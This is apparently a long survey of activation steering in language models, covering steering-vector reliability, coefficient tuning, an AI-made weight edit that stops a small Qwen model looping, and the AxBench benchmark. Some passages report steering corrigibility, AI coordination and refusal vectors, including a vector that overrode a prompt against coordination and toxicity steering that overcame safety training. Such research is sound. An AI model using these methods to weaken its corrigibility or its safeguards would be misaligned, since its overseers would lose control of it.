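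The group's printed examples used coefficients of 2 and −2, twice the strength in the table. Asked about its favourite planet, the model said it had no preferences when the refusal vector was added, but described itself as a space enthusiast and picked Earth when the vector was subtracted. Both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text to be worse at larger coefficients.

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) makes the gap between test formats one of its main criticisms of the field. It cites an evaluation in which Itamar Pres and colleagues used open-ended text and a common scale for all behaviours, and found contrastive activation addition less effective than earlier reports suggested.

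Steering adds the same vector however much of the behaviour is already present, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, so the result depends on the starting point as well as the coefficient. Without steering, the 7-billion-parameter model already gave the hallucinated answer a probability of 0.81, so adding the vector could raise the probability by at most 0.19. Adding the vector raised it by 0.09, and subtracting the vector lowered it by 0.42.

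### Prompts, fine-tuning and general knowledge

A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, can also change a chatbot's behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an instruction to be corrigible raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.79. The steering vector alone raised it to 0.83, and the two together raised it to 0.93. When the system prompt instructed the model never to coordinate with other AI systems, adding the coordination vector still raised the probability of the coordinating answer from 0.22 to 0.43.

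Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training, affected the free answers more than steering did for five of the seven behaviours. It raised the corrigibility score from 2.82 to 6.49, compared with 4.70 for steering, and both together gave 7.28. Steering did better for sycophancy, where nothing the fine-tuned model learned carried over to free answers. Combining the two had unpredictable effects, and adding the refusal vector to a model fine-tuned to refuse lowered its refusal score from 5.34 to 4.42. The group didn't optimise the fine-tuning or search widely for better prompts, so these comparisons probably favour steering somewhat.

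To check for damage to general knowledge, Panickssery and colleagues used 570 MMLU questions, ten from each of its 57 subjects, and reduced each to two options. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63. With steering, this ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, which they considered no significant change. But guessing gives 0.5 on this test, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which lowered the average to 0.57, removed almost half of the model's advantage over chance. The effect also varied between behaviours, and for most of them subtracting the vector did more harm than adding it.

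Steering did clearer damage in other tests. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that Asa Cooper Stickland's group saw it degrade answers to complex questions, in some cases by as much as if the model had been trained with half the computation.

### Results for individual inputs

An average effect can hide opposite effects on different inputs. For example, a vector that raises a score by 3 on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average gain of 1. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated the multiple-choice experiment on 40 datasets and examined each question separately. The topics included political views, religious beliefs, personality traits and attitudes to AI risk. The models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

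They measured the model's preference as the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The difference is zero when both answers are equally likely, and an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the first answer by about 2.7. Unlike a probability, it has no upper limit, so a model that already favours the answer can still show an effect.

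Tan and colleagues applied seven coefficients, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the resulting preferences. They call its slope steerability. A slope of 2 means raising the coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a negative slope means the vector shifts preferences in the wrong direction.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and some in each were negative. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. For some of the least steerable behaviours, the inputs formed two clusters, one with negative slopes. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search for the worst datasets, almost all had the same best layer as before, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failures.

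Braun later measured the problem for 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Adding the vectors with a coefficient of 1 moved the preference the wrong way on about a third of all inputs, and on 3% to 50% of inputs in individual datasets. A vector with no consistent effect would move the preference the wrong way on about half of the inputs, so the vectors at the upper end of this range had essentially no reliable effect. These figures count any fall in the preference, however small, and many of the falls may have left the model's answer unchanged.

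### Answer position and other spurious cues

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Steering worked better in a corrigibility dataset when the target answer was B, but in a dataset testing whether the model knows it is a language model, it worked better when the target was A. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", models were generally easier to steer toward "Yes", though this also varied between datasets.

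Tan and colleagues found that the slope of the fitted line depended on the answer's letter. This dependence is separate from the known tendency of language models to favour certain answer positions even without steering. A model that always leans toward A favours it more at every coefficient, which changes the line's height but not its slope. Correcting for a model's usual preference for a letter therefore doesn't remove the dependence Tan and colleagues found.

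Balancing the training questions doesn't remove it either. Tan and colleagues had already placed the target answer equally often at A and B, which cancels ℓ in the formula above. But the behaviour's own part may differ between questions with the answer at A and those with it at B, or later layers may respond differently to the same added vector. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Letters and yes-or-no answers explained much of the variation in some datasets, but less than half of it in most.

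### Transfer to changed prompts

A steering vector is only useful if it still works when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues made vectors under a neutral system prompt and tested them with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For example, when testing the vector for the belief that no humans are watching, they told the model either that it was being watched or that it wasn't. In some tests, the system prompt and the user's message contradicted each other.

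Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly stayed easy to steer when the prompt changed. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that all behaviours kept the same order. The average effect was smaller under the changed prompts, especially for Qwen. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues concluded that, since vectors that work in one setting tend to work in others, a quick test on a few contexts can show whether a vector is worth using.

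Vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts that led the unsteered model to behave similarly, though the correlations were weak. This is a drawback when steering a model toward something it rarely does.

Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, although the models differ in size, design and training data. The order of behaviours was also similar in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. Steerability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour, or on the questions that represent it, than on the model. All of these results come from multiple-choice questions, and the refusal results above show that steering can have quite different effects on free text.

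### Predictors of reliability

Braun looked for properties of the activations that could explain why some behaviours are easier to steer. He computed each steering vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. For the six most steerable behaviours, adding the vector with a coefficient of 1 raised the logit difference by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, which multiplies the typical odds of the target answer by 8 to 23.

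Braun's first predictor was agreement among the pairs, measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference vector and the steering vector. On datasets with higher agreement, steering had larger effects and moved fewer inputs the wrong way.

The steering vector is also shorter when the differences agree less, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. If all the differences have length r, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector v is exactly ‖v‖ / r. In the example with (1, 3) and (1, −3), each difference is about 3.2 times as long as the average, so the cosine similarity is about 0.32. In Llama 2, the differences for the most steerable behaviours were about twice as long as the steering vector, which corresponds to only a moderate cosine similarity of roughly 0.5. For the least steerable behaviours, they were more than four times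 as long, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of less than 0.25.

Low agreement therefore makes the vector point in a poor direction for many inputs and also makes it shorter, so a coefficient of 1 gives a weaker push. Unlike Panickssery and colleagues, Braun did not rescale the vectors to a common length. The weaker push may therefore account for some of the smaller effects, but it would not by itself explain why an input moves the wrong way.

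The second predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction. Braun projected both groups onto the line through their averages and computed

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average projections of the two groups and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. On a scale where the averages are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups gives a d′ of 4, and the groups hardly overlap. A standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1. In that case, if the projections follow a bell curve, about 16% of the negative examples already lie beyond the positive average before any steering. A position on the line then reveals little about the behaviour, and moving an activation along it is less likely to change the answer. As expected, datasets with a higher d′ were more steerable.

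Braun fitted directions to separate the two groups of activations, and they did so completely even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the directions. Each activation has 4,096 dimensions, and with that many, some direction will separate almost any two groups of that size.

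If noisy training examples caused the low agreement, better prompts should help. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt, some of which added an instruction to show the behaviour or five worked examples of it. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors' cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pointed in almost unrelated directions. No kind of prompt clearly steered better than the others, and the vectors from each kind moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) had reported the same pattern and suggested that steering fails when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

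This comparison also shows that agreement is limited as a predictor. Prompts with instructions produced much higher agreement, enough that ten pairs gave a stable vector, but the vectors steered no more reliably. This is probably because the same instruction appears in every pair, so the differences share a part that reflects its wording. Agreement can help rank behaviours when the prompts have the same format, but raising it by changing the prompts doesn't necessarily improve the vector. Braun also notes that his evidence is correlational and comes from a single model.

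The difference of means has still performed well against other linear directions, for example in Sadeghi and Becker's 2026 comparison. Braun attributes much of the unreliability to adding the same vector to every input, and suggests that behaviours with low agreement need an edit that depends on the activation.

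## A direction against repetition in a small Qwen model, and how strong a push should be

In November 2026, an edit of this kind, whose strength depends on the activation, drew wide attention under another name. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model from Alibaba that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. Astra changed 131,072 of Qwen's 873 million weights, about 0.015%. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

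Takehi and colleagues took the edit as a sign that language models will soon optimise the weights of other networks by reasoning about them. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that the edit is a special case of activation steering. The new weights push the activations along one fixed direction, and the strength of the push is a linear function of the current activations. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objected to the impression that Astra had worked just by looking at the weights. Astra wrote Python programs and ran Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems, as a human engineer might have.

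### How Astra found the direction

The prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but gave no remedy. Astra looked at Qwen's output, confirmed that loops were the main obstacle, and wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that repeats itself. As Barry (2026) describes in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Astra then ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token. It subtracted the average over the productive texts from the average over the looping ones. This difference of means, scaled to length one, is the loop direction d.

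Astra used four pairs, far fewer than the hundreds Panickssery and colleagues used for Llama 2, but recorded an activation at every token, not just at the end of each text.

Wang and colleagues found these synthetic texts substantially more effective than Qwen's real output as a source for the direction, possibly because real loops tend to come late in long answers to hard problems, so a direction built from them may also capture position and difficulty. Barry found a smaller gap. A simple repetition detector labelled Qwen's own output as looping or productive. With a direction built from that output, Qwen scored 47.8% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% with Astra's direction. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Qwen scored slightly higher with the direction from its own output (60.4% against 59.7%). Barry fitted the strength of the push separately for each direction, which may have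 made up for some of the difference between them.

### How the new weights produce a push

Finding the direction took Astra about 15 minutes. It spent about eight hours on where to push and how hard.

Each layer of Qwen contains an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. The MLP computes 3,584 numbers, z₁ to z₃₅₈₄, and adds this sum to the residual stream:

z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z₃₅₈₄w₃₅₈₄

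Each w is a column of 1,024 weights. The columns are the same for every token, while the z's depend on the text. The dot product d · wⱼ measures how much column j writes along the loop direction. Astra replaced certain columns with

wⱼ → wⱼ − α (d · wⱼ) d

so that the MLP now adds one extra term to the stream:

−α [Σ zⱼ (d · wⱼ)] d

where the sum runs over the edited columns. The sum in brackets is the amount that these columns used to write along d. The push always lies along the same line, but its size changes with the z's. With α = 1, the extra term cancels what the columns wrote along d. With α = 6, it turns an amount a into −5a, so the same columns now push the model away from looping.

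Barry lists the results of Astra's tests on practice problems, all with edits to layers 15 and 19 of the model's 24:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |

Astra used a fresh batch of problems for each test, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, cancelling the loop component helped much less than reversing it, and the random direction had almost no effect. In the final edit, Astra changed only the 64 columns per layer that wrote the most along d on looping text.

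This equivalence between weights and activations is also useful in the other direction. *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes a way to turn an existing steering vector into small weight edits to only the parts of the model that most influence the behaviour.

### What the edit changed in Qwen

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) also reports gains outside competition mathematics. The score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, and the score on IFEval rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. Before the edit, Qwen used up its allowance of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 33% afterwards.

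As Takehi and colleagues say, the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. On the same task with Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, points to a simpler remedy for Qwen. With its written reasoning switched off, the unedited model scores 41.0% on MATH-500. Most of the gain from 7.9% is therefore performance that the model had been losing to loops.

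Barry and Syed both re-ran the edited model and measured scores slightly above 50%, so the edit's effect is well established. It is less clear how reliably Astra can find such an edit. Maier notes that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each budget of forward passes, and that more passes did not always help. With 25 passes instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%.

### One formula for the strength of a push

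Astra's edit and the operations from earlier sections all fit one formula:

h → h + s(h) d

Here d is the direction, and s(h) is a number that sets the strength and may depend on the activation h. There are four common choices:

- s = c, a constant, is ordinary addition.
- s = −(h · d) is projecting out.
- s = t − (h · d) sets the projection to a target t. Karvonen and Marks used this rule when they moved race and gender projections to a midpoint.
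- s = k (w · h) is an input-dependent push. The vector w measures something about the activation, and k converts the measurement into a strength.

The table shows what each rule does to two activations, one with a projection of 2 on d and one with a projection of 0.5.

| Rule | 2 becomes | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, c = −2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Projecting out | 0 | 0 |
| Target, t = 1 | 1 | 1 |
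| Input-dependent, w = d and k = −6 | −10 | −2.5 |

A constant push keeps the two activations 1.5 apart. Projecting out the direction and setting a target both erase the difference between them. The input-dependent push, with w = d, multiplies every projection by 1 + k. With k = −6 this factor is −5, so the push reverses the order of the two activations and makes the gap five times as large.

The last rule is the most general, because w need not equal d. Wang and colleagues call w a sensing vector, which determines when the model gets a push, and d sets the direction of that push. LEACE, the erasure method from the section on word vectors, also separates these two roles and adds a constant. Separating them is useful because the direction that best detects a concept is often a poor one to steer along.

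In Astra's edit, the sensing vector reads the MLP's numbers z instead of the stream. The existing weights determine its entries, which are −α (d · wⱼ) for each edited column and zero for the rest, so they may not detect loops well. Syed found that the 64 columns in each layer write 40–56% more along d on looping text than on text that reached an answer. The edit therefore also pushes against productive reasoning, with about two thirds of the force it applies to a loop.

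### Better ways to decide when to push

Wang and colleagues kept the fixed direction but trained the sensing vector, which improved the results further. Barry chose the sensing vector with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. The push at a token is a linear function of z, so Barry could require a push of at least a certain size away from looping at tokens deep inside a loop, and almost no push at tokens well before one. Among the vectors that come closest to meeting these requirements, the program favours those whose entries have a small total size, which tend to have many zeros. Barry kept eight columns per layer. The resulting edit matched Astra's on MATH-500 (51.7% against 50.9%) while changing an eighth as many weights.

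*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to steering in general, keeping each direction fixed and learning a strength that varies with the context. This worked better than a fixed strength and took less time to tune. With few labelled examples, it matched or outperformed common forms of fine-tuning.

A constant push can nevertheless stop Qwen's loops. Syed trained small sets of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers, and in one version changed only four columns in the first three layers. Those columns multiply numbers that hardly vary from token to token, so the change adds almost the same vector at every token. To check this, Syed added three fixed vectors, one per layer, to the original model. It then solved 45.8% of 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for the model with edited weights and 11.5% for the original without the vectors.

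Which kind of edit scores higher depends on how long the answers can be. On MATH-500, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens, a closely related edit by Syed that changes 1,398 weights scored 39.5%, and Astra's edit scored 6.7%. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's scored 45.7%. Syed's edit makes the model finish early, sometimes before it reaches the right answer, while Astra's lets it reason for longer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an input-dependent strength, because the edits also act at different layers and along nearly orthogonal directions.

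Syed then put both edits into one model, using a larger trained edit of 139,750 weights. Astra's edit alone scored 52.1%. Adding the trained edit at full strength lowered the score to 49.7%, but adding it at half strength raised the score to 62.2%, and at quarter strength to 59.8%. On its own, the trained edit had scored about the same at full strength (45.6%) and half strength (46.7%), so Syed could not have found the best setting for the combination by testing that edit alone. Syed chose among the three strengths using the test problems, which probably makes 62.2% slightly too high.

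### Tuning a constant coefficient

Most steering still uses a constant strength, which experimenters usually find by trial. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) identifies choosing the layer and the strength as two common bottlenecks, which researchers typically resolve through manual sweeps. The method in that paper learns a strength for each layer and attribute, but it still needs a small sweep over two training settings.

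In a sweep, the experimenter tries every combination of several layers and coefficients on prompts not used to make the vector. Each combination gets one score for the intended effect and another for coherence, usually from a second language model. The experimenter discards every combination below a minimum coherence score, then picks the remaining one with the largest effect. Without this minimum, the sweep may select a combination that produces broken text. For example, a sentiment classifier might give its highest score to the word "wonderful" repeated fifty times.

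Sweeping ten layers and ten coefficients over 50 prompts requires generating 5,000 texts. Once the layer is chosen, binary search finds the largest acceptable coefficient with fewer tests. Suppose the text is coherent at a coefficient of 0 and incoherent at 16. The experimenter tries 8. If the text is still coherent, the limit lies between 8 and 16 and the next test is at 12; if not, the next test is at 4. Each test halves the interval, so six tests narrow it to a width of 0.25, while an evenly spaced grid with the same precision would need 63.

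Binary search assumes that coherence never improves as the coefficient rises. When scores are near the coherence floor, random variation can send the search into the wrong half, so each test needs enough prompts to give a stable average. The largest coefficient that keeps text coherent doesn't always have the largest effect. A stronger push may even have a different effect, since Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four coefficients.

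A coefficient that works at one layer often fails at another, partly because activations differ in length. Consider a push of length 5 at right angles to the activation. If the activation has length 10, the push turns it by about 27 degrees. If it has length 100, the push turns it by only 3 degrees, and the rescaling before the next layer removes most of what little effect the added length had. Experimenters can correct for this by setting

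s = r L

where L is the average length of activations at that layer and r is the relative strength, such as 0.1. Methods that rotate the activation instead of adding to it avoid the problem, because an angle means the same at any length.

The steering vectors also differ in length, so a coefficient of 1 can produce pushes of different sizes in two studies. Dividing each vector by its length removes this difference.

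Neither correction accounts for how the later layers respond. When Syed combined the three fixed vectors into one and added it to the first layer only, the model scored about 21% on MATH-500, less than half its score with one vector in each of the three layers. Syed doesn't know exactly why the placement matters so much. The effect was also far from proportional to the strength of the edit. Syed split the 1,398-weight edit into two parts. With either part alone, the model finished its reasoning on about 60 to 65 of 500 problems, compared with about 342 when both were applied. A sweep that stopped at the weaker setting would have missed most of the effect.

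### The cost in text quality

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured both the intended effect of steering on ordinary text and its side effects. They steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each steering vector was a difference of means from 100 pairs of texts, and the coefficients ranged from −5 to 5. For comparison, they also asked for each property in the prompt.

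The table shows average scores for news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Lower complexity scores mean simpler language, and in that row a positive coefficient and the encouraging prompt are both meant to make the language simpler.

| Property | −2 | −1 | Unsteered | +1 | +2 | Discouraging prompt | Encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
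| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Complexity | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 | 7.19 | 5.00 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 increased the sentiment score by 0.28, and raising it from 1 to 2 had about twice the effect, adding 0.59. Complexity fell at a coefficient of 1 but rose again at 2, where the scores also varied much more between summaries. Topic scores rose up to a coefficient of 2 but fell at 5 because the text had broken down.

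How strongly a model can be steered before its text gets worse depends on the property being steered. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering for sentiment with coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5 left the summaries about as close to human-written ones as before. Outside that range, quality fell steadily. Steering for toxicity substantially damaged quality at coefficients above 1, but the summaries became toxic only at about 2. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety training, which steering could overcome only by moving the activations far from their usual range. In all the models, coefficients above 2 or below −2 clearly degraded the text.

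As steering grew stronger, the models first invented facts that suited it, such as good news that the article did not contain. Sentiment steering caused this more often than readability steering, which concerns style more than content. At higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the direction, and the toxicity vector often produced loops of toxic keywords. A coherence floor catches these loops but may miss the invented facts, because a summary can be fluent, relevant and false. The judge therefore also needs to compare each summary with its source.

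A weaker push is enough when the prompt asks for the same quality. In Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 to move average sentiment to roughly 0.5, but a coefficient of only 0.5 had the same effect when the prompt also asked for optimism. Combining steering with a matching prompt also made summaries by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model much more toxic at moderate strengths, which neither method did alone. Prompts alone hardly affected quality, and in larger models they controlled the summaries about as well as steering did. The case for steering alone is therefore strongest in small models, although they lose quality at lower steering strengths than larger models do.

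### Whether larger models counteract the push

If larger models resist steering, the range between a push that is too weak to work and one that ruins the text could shrink or disappear. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 post, describes a small test of this with Gemma 3 models. The experimenter tried to make the models say that a caracara, which is a kind of falcon, is an owl, using the difference between their activations on "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. Five simple programming questions measured the damage to other abilities. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still program, but the larger ones became incoherent first. On two more questions, tried on the three smallest models, the usable range also narrowed as model size increased.

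Braun and colleagues found the opposite for text quality. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at strengths that badly degraded smaller ones, and steering for the intended properties also worked better in them. Both results can hold if a model's resistance depends on what the steering is meant to change. A large model may store a fact in many layers, so that later layers restore the right answer after a push at one of them, whereas a more cheerful tone doesn't conflict with the task of summarising an article. The person who ran the Gemma test similarly attributed most of the difficulty to the choice of a specific false fact, but remained worried by the trend with size. One pair of words is also a weak basis for a steering vector, and a commenter who had steered Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters with a different method saw no clear decline as model size increased.

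## Comparing ways to find a direction on 500 concepts

The word-vector, Llama and Qwen experiments used different models, data and measures, so their scores can't show which method of finding a direction works best. In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford compared the main methods in a single benchmark, *AxBench*, using the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Asking for a concept in the prompt steered the models better than any direction did, and the directions that detected concepts best were mostly poor at steering.

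### Concepts, data and scores

The benchmark has four settings: layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model, and layers 20 and 31 of the larger one. Each setting has its own list of 500 concepts, most of them topics, such as terms related to apple trees. For each concept, the training data consist of 72 responses that answer an instruction and include the concept, and 72 ordinary responses to other instructions. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote the responses that include the concept. Producing the data for one concept costs less than a cent.

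To test a steering method, the experimenters apply it while Gemma responds to ten new instructions. They use five of these to choose the coefficient for each concept and the other five to score the result. A judge model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

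The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Suppose a strong push makes the model write "apple orchard apple orchard" whatever the instruction. That response gets 2 for the concept and 0 for the other two scores, for a plain average of 0.67. An unsteered response that ignores the concept gets 0, 2 and 2, for a plain average of 1.33. Under a plain average, not steering would therefore beat many real attempts at steering. The harmonic mean gives both responses zero, so a method can't make up for ruined text by mentioning the concept more often.

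### Directions from means, variance and classifiers

The simplest direction in the comparison is the difference of means, here taken over all the tokens in the two sets of responses.

The leading principal component is the direction along which activations vary most after their mean is subtracted. This direction may be unrelated to the concept. Suppose the activations without the concept are (0, 4) and (0, −4), and those with it are (1, 4) and (1, −4). The concept adds (1, 0), which is also the difference of means. But the activations vary far more along the second axis, so the leading component is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the concept direction.

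Applying the method to differences between pairs may not help. Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, the differences have no variance and the leading component is undefined. The 2016 work on gender avoided this problem by finding the direction with the largest squared projections without first subtracting the average difference.

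A linear classifier predicts the probability that a token comes from text with the concept:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Gradient descent adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the predictions match the labels. The experimenter then discards b and uses w as the steering direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model seems to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be orthogonal. Each activation is a sum of several of these directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels to separate each sum into its parts. It learns from the activations at one layer of a language model whose weights stay fixed.

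The first half of the network, the encoder, computes one number for each of tens of thousands of features:

zⱼ = eⱼ · h + bⱼ if this is at least a threshold θⱼ, and otherwise 0

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from these numbers:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b₀

Training adjusts all the vectors, constants and thresholds to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of features with zⱼ above 0)

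The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises using many features at once, so the features are "sparse", meaning only a few are active on any token.

Each feature therefore has two vectors. The encoder vector eⱼ detects the feature, and the decoder vector dⱼ is what the feature contributes to the activation. Steering uses the decoder vector, either by adding it with a constant coefficient or by fixing the feature's value at some number α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the second method. They replace zⱼ with α, run the decoder, and add back the error h − ĥ so that nothing the autoencoder failed to copy gets lost. Everything else cancels, which leaves

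h → h + (α − zⱼ) dⱼ

This resembles setting a projection to a target, except that the encoder measures how much of the feature is already present.

The features come without names, so a language model usually reads passages on which a feature is highly active and writes a label for it. The 500 concepts in each setting come from such labels for Gemma Scope, Google's collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. Every concept in the benchmark therefore had a feature that supposedly represented it, which should have given autoencoders an advantage.

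### Vectors trained by gradient descent

None of these methods considers what the model will write after the push. A trained vector does. The experimenter adds αv to the activations, feeds the model an instruction x and a response y that contains the concept, and minimises

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, with αv added)

The sum runs over the tokens of the response. Gradients pass back through the later layers to v, and training changes only v. The trained v maximizes the probability of responses that contain the concept, and it need not resemble the activations on such text.

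The benchmark paper also introduces ReFT-r1, a variant that trains one vector for both detection and steering. A token's detection score is its projection on the vector, or zero if the projection is negative. During training, the largest of these scores set the steering strength.

### Results for steering and detection

The table shows the steering scores out of 2. Most come from Stanford NLP's *AxBench* leaderboard. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for Gemma to include the concept. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning.

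| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Leading principal component | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
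| Classifier weights | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

A response scores either 0 or at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83% of the responses steered with autoencoder features failed completely on at least one of the three criteria.

Prompting had the best average by a wide margin. Fine-tuning's lead over steering is less clear than the benchmark's summary suggests. LoReFT could also count as steering, because it trains a more flexible edit to the activations at several layers and doesn't change the model's weights. LoRA, which changes the weights by adding small trained matrices, scored 0.602 at layer 20 of the larger model, slightly below ReFT-r1's 0.630.

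To test detection, each method scored new texts for the concept. Results are reported as the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The difference of means, the classifier and ReFT-r1 all averaged about 0.94, compared with 0.70 for autoencoder features and 0.65 for the leading principal component. The classifier weights were among the best directions for detection and the worst for steering. ReFT-r1 did well at both, so a single vector can do both if it is trained for both.

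### Why a good detector can steer badly

Besides neglecting noisy axes that carry part of the concept, a classifier may give weight to parts of the activation that don't represent the concept, because those parts help it cancel noise. Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed this for brain imaging in 2014, and Jørgensen and Hansen cite them as a reason to steer with an autoencoder's decoder vectors instead of its encoder vectors.

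For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, c + n and 0.1n, where c is 1 in text with the concept and 0 in other text, and n is unrelated noise. The first number minus ten times the second is exactly c, so a classifier with weights (1, −10) never makes a mistake. But the concept only changes the first number, so its direction is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the classifier's weights. Adding a vector of length 10 along the classifier's direction raises the first number by about 1 and lowers the second, which is unrelated to the concept, by almost 10.

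The difference of means doesn't have this problem, because the noise averages out. Im and Li proved that adding it to activations without a behaviour brings them closer, in mean squared distance, to their counterparts with the behaviour than adding any other constant vector. They also compared methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, using Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice questions and tuning the coefficient separately for each method. The average probability of the corrigible answer was 86% with the difference of means, 79% with classifier weights and 64% with the leading component of the differences. For refusal, the figures were 88%, 79% and 64%, in the same order.

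*AxBench* found the same ranking, apart from a near tie between the last two, but the difference of means still scored less than half as much as ReFT-r1. Im and Li's proof is about distances between activations. Activations on a finished text about apple trees contain, among other things, the information that apple trees have come up, but later layers may use it little when choosing the next word. A vector can therefore match that information closely without making the model bring up apple trees. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it adjusts the vector based on the text that the model would produce.

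### Choosing autoencoder features by their effects

The same gap could explain why autoencoders did so badly, since their labels describe the text that activates a feature, not what amplifying it does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) therefore gave each feature an input score, for how well it captures a pattern in the text the model reads, and an output score, for whether it has an understandable effect on the text the model writes. They found that few features scored highly on both.

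Dropping the features with low output scores improved steering by a factor of two to three. On the benchmark's leaderboard, the filtered features scored 0.546 and 0.470 in the two settings of the larger model, up from 0.191 and 0.140. These scores are about level with ReFT-r1's. However, the filter discards concepts whose features steer poorly, while the other methods had to steer for all 500 concepts.

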